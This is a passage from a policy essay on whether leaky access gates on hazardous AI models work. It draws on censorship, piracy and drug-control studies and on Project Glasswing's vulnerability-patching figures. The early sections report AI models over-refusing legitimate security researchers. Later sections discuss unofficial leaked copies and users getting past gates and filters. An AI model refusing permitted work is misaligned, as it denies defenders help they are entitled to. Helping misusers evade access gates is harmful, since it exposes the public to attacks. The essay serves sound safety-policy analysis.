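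The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant passed the identity check but was refused anyway, and support staff couldn't explain why. Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved the same person instantly. The applicant suspected a software fault. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers are leaving American models for open-source ones, some of them Chinese, but doesn't give a number. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organisations to track how often models refuse their requests. If enough of them did this and published the results, there would be some data to test the argument.

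The best reply is that much of this burden comes from how developers run the gates, which they can change. Pogorelec reports that in November Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor (about 60 per cent fewer in security and 40 per cent fewer in biology). Anthropic had also expanded the programme through which security professionals apply for Mythos. Business customers outside that programme could use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws, which gives defenders much of the benefit without open-ended use of the model.

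Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, many of the earlier blocks probably protected nobody, as the critics said, and a developer can remove much of the burden on legitimate users while keeping the gate. Moussouris wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to hinder defenders. Saxe would go further and make the best hacking capabilities widely available on hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. That would give up most of the vetting, but the developer could still cut people off.

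I find this the most persuasive of the critics' arguments. It can show that a gate does more harm than good, but not that the gate stops no attackers.

### False confidence and concentrated power

The complaint that best fits the term security theatre is that managers who believe a dangerous model is locked away may put off repairs. Baloo advises security chiefs to assume that their adversaries have capable models and to "plan for capability parity rather than capability exclusivity".

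The charge that leaky gates create a false sense of security needs evidence that people did relax, and the events of 2026 mostly suggest the opposite. The Standard reported that within days of the restricted release of Mythos Preview, the heads of major American banks met the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve to discuss its dangers. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. A developer that restricts a model and loudly explains why may frighten people into action. A licence form on an obscure dataset has no such effect, and the dataset's owner might well overestimate the protection it gives. That is a reason to describe the gate more honestly, but it doesn't show that the gate is useless.

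The worry about power is better supported. Provos objects to a legal framework that Anthropic has proposed for large developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would face outside evaluations, and courts could fine them or pause their releases. Anthropic already pays for the staff that such a regime requires, so Provos thinks the law would turn an existing expense into a barrier against competitors. He notes that the makers of GLM 5.2 charge $4.40 per million output tokens (word fragments), while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5.

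That is an argument against a law that binds everyone. A company that gates only its own model leaves its rivals free to sell theirs, and may lose customers to them. But the company still chooses who receives protection first. OpenAI said in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", although its own programme also decides this, for more people.

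Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. For many of the others, a downloadable model is one of the few ways to have a capable system under their own control. He argues that if governments restrict such models and offer nothing in return, these countries will depend more on foreign providers, and some users will move to places where nobody supervises them.

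His evidence for the second effect is indirect. One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that determined buyers can get around restrictions, but they had to run a criminal operation to do it. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But those were everyday public tools, and breaking an office rule is much easier than getting hold of a gated hacking model.

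Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but he argues that the gain may disappear unless people also get a supervised alternative, such as monitored cloud services at subsidised prices. A vetted programme with broad admission comes close to that. He would rather put controls into the chips themselves. He answers the objection that people will evade those controls by pointing out that door locks are worth having even though they don't stop every burglary, an argument that could also be made for leaky access gates.

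Concentration of power is a drawback of access gates, and it grows as the gates cover more. Restricting a few hundred questions about pathogens gives hardly anyone power over anyone else, but requiring a licence for every highly capable model could give a handful of companies and governments a great deal of it.

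## Do people use a way round an obstacle when one exists?

Many people don't use a way round an obstacle, even when it is easy and well known. Researchers have measured this for blocked websites, pirated films and games, and an illegal drug whose makers suddenly lost their main suppliers. Some leaky barriers cut use to a small fraction of its expected level, while others mostly led people to switch to a similar site. None of these studies involved hazardous AI material, but the differences between their results help explain what makes a leaky barrier work.

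### When people don't much want what is behind it

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites on the mainland. People can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that passes their traffic through a computer abroad. In 2015 VPNs cost at most about $25 a month, some were free, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use. Even so, estimates of the share of internet users who had one ranged from about 1 to 15 per cent.

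Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether cost and inconvenience kept students from using tools to bypass internet censorship. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used such a tool. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to a premium VPN that took less than a minute to set up.

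Among students who received the VPN and nothing else, only 55 per cent activated it, despite repeated reminders. Other students won a free account with a video service, announced in the same way, and 86 per cent of them activated it within a week, so the low figure for the VPN wasn't due to missed messages. Of those who activated the VPN, 73 per cent became active users, and under 5 per cent of these read foreign news sites more than twice a week. So at most about two in every hundred students given the VPN regularly used this free, fast and easy tool to read the news that the firewall blocks.

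Another group got the VPN and newsletters. For two months the newsletters described blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from Chinese coverage, and the students' reading barely changed. For the next two months the newsletters included quizzes. Students could earn $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They began to read the site and kept reading it after the payments stopped. At the end, about 23 per cent of this group paid to keep the VPN.

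The newsletters told students where to look and had little effect, yet Yang concluded in a summary by the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look". The students seem to have changed their behaviour because they tried the site and found it worth their time. By the same reasoning, news that a hazardous model has leaked might attract fewer casual misusers than a free website where they can try the model.

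The low figures describe only the students who didn't already have a way round. At the more selective university, 22 per cent of participants had a VPN or something similar before the experiment began, and they most resemble determined misusers. Chen and Yang also couldn't see what students read on Facebook or Twitter, because those sites encrypt their traffic. Students at elite universities also aren't typical of people in China.

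In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts explains how a government can control information with a barrier that people can cross. As Chen and Yang describe her account, the Chinese government concentrates on the gatekeepers that carry information. It puts few explicit limits on individual readers and exploits their low demand with frictions such as slow connections. Because readers are impatient, making information slightly harder to get can greatly reduce how much they consume, especially if they don't notice the censorship. Chen and Yang think the government could do far more to disrupt VPNs, which let people get around the barrier, but presumably holds back because many businesses rely on them.

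Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, estimate that Hong Kong, which China's firewall didn't cover, had about 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user as the mainland. The estimate rests on a small sample of posts, and the two places differ in other ways, but a difference that large is hard to explain without the firewall.

### When the barrier is sudden

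On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which was popular on the mainland. This time far more people got round the firewall. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China that September and October. In their sample, the number of people posting on an average day fell from 6,368 to 3,376 after the block. About 53 per cent therefore carried on, which required a VPN or something like it.

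Some of them already had a VPN, but many didn't. VPN Express, an iPhone app, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth in the Chinese download rankings. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that users on one forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials every minute. The people who persisted had received more likes and comments before the block than those who gave up, so they presumably had more to lose.

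Once people had a VPN to get round the Instagram block, they could reach every other blocked site too. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block. Nearly 80 per cent of the accounts the newcomers first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but by their second day they mentioned Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, and it lasted. In 2017 they looked at the people discussing the death of Liu Xiaobo, a dissident and Nobel laureate, on Chinese-language Twitter. About three times as many of these people had joined in the week of the block as in an average week shortly before it.

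The gateway effect differs from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people want to see it. Instagram lost nearly half its active users, so the block achieved much of its immediate aim, but it weakened the firewall elsewhere. Chen and Yang saw something closer to the Streisand effect in 2016, when some of their students realised that the firewall had blocked *The Economist* and began spending more time on it.

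The main weakness of the 53 per cent figure is that people who tag their location are a small minority and may be unusually keen users. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people got round the block, but this depends on guesses about how many users tag their posts and how often they post. App rankings and views of blocked Wikipedia pages, which don't depend on tagging, moved in the same direction.

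Hobbs and Roberts expect a block to backfire mainly when it is sudden, when people can't easily replace what they have lost, and when they are unlikely to be punished for evading it. They suggest that the Chinese government may have slowed Google down for years to wean people off it before blocking it outright in 2014.

Restricting access to an AI model is more likely to backfire when a developer or a government withdraws one that people already rely on. A gate that is in place from the day of release, like Anthropic's on Mythos Preview, doesn't disrupt anyone's habits. The US order of June 2026 suddenly took Fable 5 away from Anthropic's customers, but they had used it for only a few days and could turn to other strong models. If a popular model disappeared after a year and nothing comparable was available, many harmless users would probably learn to find and run unofficial copies. Some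 would write tutorials and build convenient tools, which casual misusers could then use as well.

### When there are other places to go

In 2012, British courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, the country's most popular piracy site at the time. They ordered blocks on 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014, which let researchers compare weak and strong versions of the same barrier. The pirated films stayed online, and people could still reach them through other sites or a VPN.

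Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. Their data for the 2014 blocks covered 24,620 people. The blocks applied to nearly everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so they compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all.

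Blocking The Pirate Bay alone achieved little. Visits to the site fell by 80 to 95 per cent, but its users went to other piracy sites and to VPNs, and their use of paid services didn't rise for long. After the 2013 blocks, affected users visited paid services more and one type of piracy site less, but they also used VPNs more. After the 2014 blocks, affected users visited even unblocked piracy sites less, and their use of paid streaming services rose by 7 to 12 per cent.

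Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of searching and learning. People who lose one favourite piracy site probably know another, but if they lose twenty, they have to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk malware. A paid service may then look like less trouble.

The most committed pirates in the 2014 data were 122 people who had visited the blocked sites at least 50 times a month. Their average visits to all piracy sites, blocked or not, fell from about 264 a month to about 78. Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next. The blocks may well have made these people's piracy less frequent, but 78 visits a month is still a lot.

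There are other reasons for caution. Heavy users had begun to visit the unblocked sites slightly less before the 2014 blocks, so Danaher and colleagues make no claim about the exact size of that effect. For 2012 and 2013 they had only averages for ten groups of users. An earlier version of the study, by Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018), discloses that the film industry's trade association gives money to their research centre but has no control over the work. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*).

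The earlier research that Danaher and colleagues review mostly fits their explanation. When the authorities closed Kino.to, a popular German site that linked to pirated films, new sites replaced it and legal viewing didn't rise. After the closure of Megaupload, which stored files rather than linking to them, Hollywood's digital revenue rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. Book sales rose by about 15 per cent after a company got pirated copies taken down and removed from search results.

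This suggests that takedown requests for leaked AI models are worth making, but that a developer should send many at once. Meta's takedowns after the LLaMA leak were piecemeal, so people who wanted the model still had an obvious place to go, much as The Pirate Bay's users did in 2012. If a developer could get hosting sites and search engines to act on the same day, it would have a better chance of discouraging casual misusers.

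### How long the obstacle holds

A barrier that is certain to fail can still be worth having if most of the losses it prevents would come in the first few weeks. Game publishers often use Denuvo, software that stops people from running unpaid copies until somebody cracks it. The researcher William Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, a large online games shop, between September 2014 and December 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), he estimated that a game loses about 20 per cent of its revenue if the crack comes in the first week, 5 per cent if it comes after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve.

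These estimates depend on games being cracked at more or less random times. If hackers cracked the most popular games first, a comparison between early and late cracks would partly reflect popularity. Heise's *Games* reports that expensive or well-reviewed games weren't cracked faster than others, which makes this problem somewhat less likely. The main weakness, which Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes, is that Volckmann had no direct sales data and used Steam reviews and player counts instead.

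Even a crack in the first week left about 80 per cent of a game's revenue intact. Most would-be buyers apparently still bought the game when they could have had it for free. Some presumably wanted to pay the developer or feared malware. Wanting to pay the developer wouldn't restrain a misuser, so the figure probably overstates how many misusers would ignore a leaked model.

Games earn most of their money soon after release, which is why twelve weeks of protection is enough. Publishers don't always get that long. Techopedia's *Lego Batman Crack Creates DRM Nightmare for Denuvo* describes a crack on the day of release. The harm a model or dataset can do doesn't fade on its own the way game sales do. If a gate delays a leak by twelve weeks and nothing else changes, much of the harm may happen twelve weeks later.

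In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that seem to have supplied more than half of the chemicals that methamphetamine makers relied on. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and use of the drug among people under arrest by 55 per cent. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

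The effect was largely temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity, hospital admissions and arrests took up to eighteen months to come close to theirs. So the barrier's value depends on the measure. Someone who watched only the price would have concluded by the autumn that the operation had failed, although hospital admissions were still below their old level.

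This was a single event, and other changes in the same months may explain some of the fall, but they are unlikely to explain all of it because it was so large and abrupt. American states later restricted medicines that people can use to make the drug. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used the states' different start dates to estimate that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. This result is weaker than it looks because users in a state with fewer laboratories can buy drugs made elsewhere.

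Acting suddenly helped the American authorities but hurt the Chinese ones. This is probably because VPNs already existed in 2014 and an Instagram user could install one within minutes, whereas drug makers had to find new sources of a physical chemical. A developer that suddenly tightens a gate after a copy has leaked is in the Chinese government's position. If no copy has leaked and misusers would have to wait for someone to train an equivalent, the developer is closer to the drug agency's position.

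### Gated and ungated copies of AI models

A more direct test would compare how many people download a harmless model through a gate with how many download an ungated copy of the same files. No good measurement of this kind is widely known. The existing evidence is anecdotal, like the stories about Meta's Llama models. These stories show that people who want a model can get it, but not how many others gave up.

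Hugging Face's public download counts are a poor measure of how many people go around a gate, because they count requests for files, not people, and one automated system may fetch the same model many times. Many unofficial copies are compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, and people may choose them for that reason even if they could have passed the gate. The counts also leave out file-sharing networks and copies shared between friends. Most importantly, they leave out everyone who saw the form and closed the page, who are the people friction turns away.

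A hosting company could learn much more by gating a random half of a few hundred harmless datasets and recording how many separate visitors asked for access, gave up, or went to an ungated copy elsewhere on the site. Most of those visitors would be researchers and hobbyists, so the results would provide little direct evidence about people with bad intentions. But the company could estimate how much an ordinary form or a week's wait discourages people with an ordinary level of interest.

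### How far the comparison goes

The studies are most useful for thinking about casual misusers, who are probably much like other impatient people online. If the only leaked copies of a model are hard to find, need unusual hardware and offer little more than the models anyone can use legally, most casual misusers will probably give up. A developer can influence how easy the copies are to find and how attractive the legal alternatives are, but it has little control over how badly people want the material.

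Film pirates and VPN users have to get round the barrier repeatedly, which gives the authorities more chances to stop them. For example, the Chinese government made VPNs harder to use a few months after it blocked Instagram. A misuser who relies on an access leak also has to keep getting round the barrier, but one who exploits a copy leak needs to succeed only once.

Model files also spread differently from news, because someone who passes on a file passes on all of it, while people forget, misunderstand or don't mention what they have read. When a student in Chen and Yang's study read about a censored event, a roommate was only about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

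AI may weaken the kind of friction these studies measured. Much of the effect came from people's reluctance to search for an unfamiliar site or learn a new tool. A capable AI agent can keep searching and explain each step to a beginner. The studies all predate such agents, so they probably overstate how hard it now is to find a way round.

The most important difference is that these studies count many users who each do a little. A barrier that stops 95 per cent of them prevents most of the activity it was meant to prevent. Fraud and routine hacking may be similar, because the total harm depends largely on how many people take part. But a catastrophe, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, may need only one person.

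A leaky gate can still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but this depends on who gets through. Suppose that 1,000 people would try to misuse a model, that they act independently, and that a gate turns away 950 of them. If each person has one chance in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe, the gate reduces the chance that at least one of them succeeds from about 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. Now suppose that the 950 were never capable of it, and that each of the 50 who get through has one chance in 50. The risk is then about 64 per cent with or without the gate. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

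People who get round barriers seem to differ from those who don't. Chen and Yang's existing VPN users came from richer and politically better connected families than the other students. Before the Instagram block, according to Hobbs and Roberts, mainland Twitter users seemed more technically skilled and more interested in politics than users of Weibo, the Chinese equivalent. Critics of leaky gates are therefore right to worry that the most capable people will get through. Some who get through will probably still lack the laboratory skills to use a dangerous model, however badly they want one. Even so, the share of people a gate turns away will probably overstate how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

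For the same reason, neither the 53 per cent of Instagram users who carried on nor any other figure from these studies is a sound estimate of the evasion share, the fraction of the harm possible under open release that remains possible once a gated model or dataset has leaked. The methamphetamine study comes closest, because it counted hospital admissions as well as users. But most of the harm it measured came from many people each using a drug, so it is little guide to what one skilled person could do with a leaked file.

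## What can defenders do with the time?

Delay alone mostly postpones harm. If nobody repairs software while a gate holds, criminals who later get the model will find the same flaws they would have found at the start.

If defences do improve, the gain depends on how fast. The adaptation rate is the proportional fall per month in the harm the material can do. At 10 per cent a month, a model that escapes after six months can do about 53 per cent of the harm it could have done on the first day. At 1 per cent a month, it can still do 94 per cent. (Both rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured one.)

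### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, named this period the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the limited time between when the most advanced models gain a capability and when that capability spreads to everyone else. During that time, defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

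Toner starts from the falling cost of copying a capability. The first developer to reach it may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later it can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. A government that wanted to keep it from everyone permanently would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck.

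So Toner opposes indefinite restriction but favours temporary restriction, which delays the end of the buffer. Better forecasting can also lengthen the buffer by making it start earlier. In 2025 she judged that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping them. A developer that tests for dangerous abilities and publishes the results can therefore give defenders extra months, even if its gate fails early.

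She admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any leak.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe how defenders can limit the harm from an AI capability after it spreads. In their account, someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Access gates target the spread, while adaptation targets the steps after it. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less worthwhile, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage. Against attacks on hospital computers, for example, governments could cooperate to catch intruders, software makers could repair flaws, and hospitals could install backup power.

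Time alone doesn't produce any of this. According to Bernardi and colleagues, somebody has to identify the threat, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Efforts stall because too few people understand the problem, institutions lack money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. The paper recommends staged release, in which developers widen access gradually, to give people more time.

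### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether defenders use the time that a delay gives them. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). By the launch, maintainers had already fixed some of the flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker connect to any machine running it and crash it.

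Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Most of the partners' work on their own code is hard to check because companies rarely describe a flaw before their customers have the fix. Mozilla is an exception. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

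Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, is easier to track. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes a running count on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the dashboard's figures for May.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
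|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 1,587 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding flaws is now quicker than the work that follows. One of six outside security firms usually has to reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is. Someone then has to check whether a fix exists and write a report for the maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws.

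Confirmed flaws then wait again to be reported. By May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity but had not yet managed to report another 827. During the wait, other people may find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 cases in which someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. The people who found those flaws were helpful, but an attacker could have found them first.

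Maintainers have to design a fix, test it and release it. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet. By November maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports (71 per cent) and patched 629. Most reports evidently reach somebody, and more of them stall between the reply and the fix than go unanswered.

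Part of that loss is harmless, because many reports don't need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and had nine still to assess. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The count of unpatched reports therefore overstates the remaining danger. But false alarms still take up time that volunteers could have spent on real flaws.

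Users still have to install the patch. Anthropic warns that its count of patches doesn't show how widely people have installed them, and nobody seems to have measured this. CNews' *Дальше будет хуже* (2026), a Russian article based on *New York Times* reporting, cites specialists who say that most real attacks still exploit old, well-known flaws that companies failed to fix before 2026. If that is right, installation may be the biggest obstacle, and a model that finds new flaws does little to remove it.

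### Were too few flaws patched?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (8 June 2026), Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He thought something about the data was "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched 75, or 14 per cent.

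Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low count of fixed flaws in its May update. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count misses them. Anthropic also conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

By 20 August the 90-day window had closed on all 1,596 flaws, of every severity, that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for those early reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them after more than five months. The true share is probably lower, since some patches must have been for later reports. Unannounced fixes would raise it, and so would duplicates among the early reports, since Anthropic has removed many duplicates from its totals. But the window clearly wasn't the main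 reason for the shortfall, and Schneier was right to be unimpressed by the number of patches.

Between May and November, maintainers released about 100 patches a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to work through the roughly 4,450 reports still open, though many will need no patch.

An outside count from VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, looks worse. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, found only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, and only 15 of those were new since September. The dashboard's total rose by about 200 over the same period, and nobody seems to have explained the difference. Garrity has separately traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, so the ledger is probably incomplete.

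Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, because they would show attackers where to look. As a partial substitute, the ledger lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Once Anthropic publishes the full description, anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that the text hasn't changed, but outsiders can't use the fingerprint to judge whether the flaw was serious.

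Garrity also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and he doubts that the rest were as dangerous as the launch implied. He may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders had patched the important flaws before attackers found them, so it is weak evidence either way.

The share of flaws patched is also a poor measure of safety, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has ten serious flaws and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 97 per cent. If the maintainers patch five, the chance is still 83 per cent, and if they patch nine, it falls to 30 per cent. Most of the benefit comes near the end of the work, so if a gate fails when the work is half done, defenders may have gained much less than half the benefit.

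### Companies that fix their own code

Organisations with paid staff and control over their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes repairs. In its first three weeks, it helped customers patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November in response to Anthropic's reports.

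Those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. This supports the critics who say that defenders don't need a gated model to make progress. Anthropic still gives the gate some credit, saying that the publicity around Glasswing prompted many organisations to scan their code with whatever models they could get. That seems plausible. Defenders without access to a gated model can still benefit from the warning that its release provides, if they have the staff to act on it.

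Anthropic has tried to ease the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare, and that the company would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. On 8 October the company launched a scanner that maintainers can run on request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that maintainers then have to sort the results themselves. This shifts the checking from Anthropic to them, which helps only projects with time to spare.

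Funding maintainers addresses the problem more directly. The Atlantic Council reports that in March 2026 seven technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, funded $12.5 million in grants to help open-source projects sort and repair reported flaws. The grants came before Mythos Preview was announced, so defenders had begun to prepare for a flood of reports without waiting for this gate.

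### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June, nine weeks after it restricted Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how soon the release came after the company had said that no existing safeguards were sufficient. As late as 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

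The safeguards were Fable 5's automatic filters. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, they covered chemistry, copying the model's abilities and building advanced AI, as well as hacking and biology. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered security professionals its strongest models at three levels of access, and it blocks fewer requests from those who qualify.

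If attackers can get round those filters, the buffer ended in June after nine weeks, which is less than the 90 days that maintainers normally have to fix one flaw. If the filters hold, ordinary customers got a better general assistant and attackers gained little.

The buffer also ends when someone else offers an equivalent model without safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027, and maintainers would be wise to plan on the earlier date. The unapproved users who reached Mythos Preview on its first day were few and apparently harmless, so in practice they didn't end the buffer. A criminal group with the same access could have ended it for its own targets.

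### The cost of hurrying

Defenders can patch faster by testing less, and some may have done so in late 2026. CNews reports that Microsoft issued more than 1,400 fixes in October, about ten times its usual number. In November, outages hit Microsoft's email, Apple's services, several banks, an internal system at the National Security Agency and, for a time, all commercial flights in the United States.

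The number of these failures caused by rushed repairs is disputed. Adevărul's *Avertismentul experților după „Octombrie Negru"* (2026), which also draws on the *New York Times*, says that American officials blamed hurried security updates for several of the failures, though not for the grounded flights. Microsoft denied any connection with AI or a cyberattack. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) says that only the National Security Agency's outage has been explicitly and publicly linked to the repair of a flaw that AI helped find.

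Defenders hurry because they expect attackers to be quick. The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth claimed in a post quoted in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* (2026) that the average time to exploit a flaw is now minus seven days. If so, attackers typically strike before the public warning or the fix. She gave no source, so the figure deserves caution. But if it is even roughly right, defenders gain more by finding flaws privately, since a public warning would come too late.

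This is an argument for longer delays. An extra month lets a bank try an update on a few machines before installing it on thousands. The response also depends on somebody coordinating the work, which is a weakness. Mother Jones reports that the American government's main civilian cybersecurity agency has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, which proposed in the spring to cut $700 million from the agency's programmes. What Bernardi and colleagues call institutional capacity shrank in the months when defenders most needed it.

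### Biological hazards

Software is a favourable case because a maintainer can write a fix in days and send it to every user over the internet. People's immune systems can't be updated that way. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, building the capacity to produce them quickly, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She offers this as a non-expert's sketch, but most of these are standard biosecurity proposals.

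A government with the money can buy masks within months. Screening DNA orders takes longer to set up. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening is an access gate on a physical good, and it leaks if even one supplier doesn't check, so it needs rules that cover nearly all suppliers. The US government called for a screening framework in October 2023, published one in April 2024 and ordered its revision in May 2025, so the rules were still unsettled after a year and a half.

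Vaccines take even longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast and relied on many years of earlier research. Scientists have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades. An AI model might speed up vaccine design, but trials and manufacturing would still take time.

A gate that delays access by a few months therefore reduces biological risk by a smaller proportion than hacking risk. The delay could still prevent more harm in absolute terms, because a pandemic could kill millions of people. But for defences that take a long time to put in place, early warning probably matters more than the strength of the gate. Six months is too short for a vaccine programme, but a forecast two years ahead might leave enough time for a screening law.

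Defenders against biological threats also have much less time to react after a gate fails. A software maintainer who hears of a leak can still patch before many attackers strike. A new pathogen might spread for weeks before anyone identified it, and a vaccine developed in response would arrive after much of the damage. Bernardi and colleagues warn that slow adaptation is especially dangerous where even a temporary failure can do irreversible damage. Yet governments find it easier to fund pandemic defences after an outbreak than before one, and they face no deadline while a gate appears to be working.

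### Test datasets

When a test leaks, evaluators can usually restore it by writing new questions. In 2024 Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 arithmetic problems to match a popular public test, and some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had learned the old ones. The same method would work for a hazard test, though hiring virologists to write questions would cost more than hiring people to write school arithmetic problems. Evaluators would also have to rerun older models on the new questions before comparing scores.

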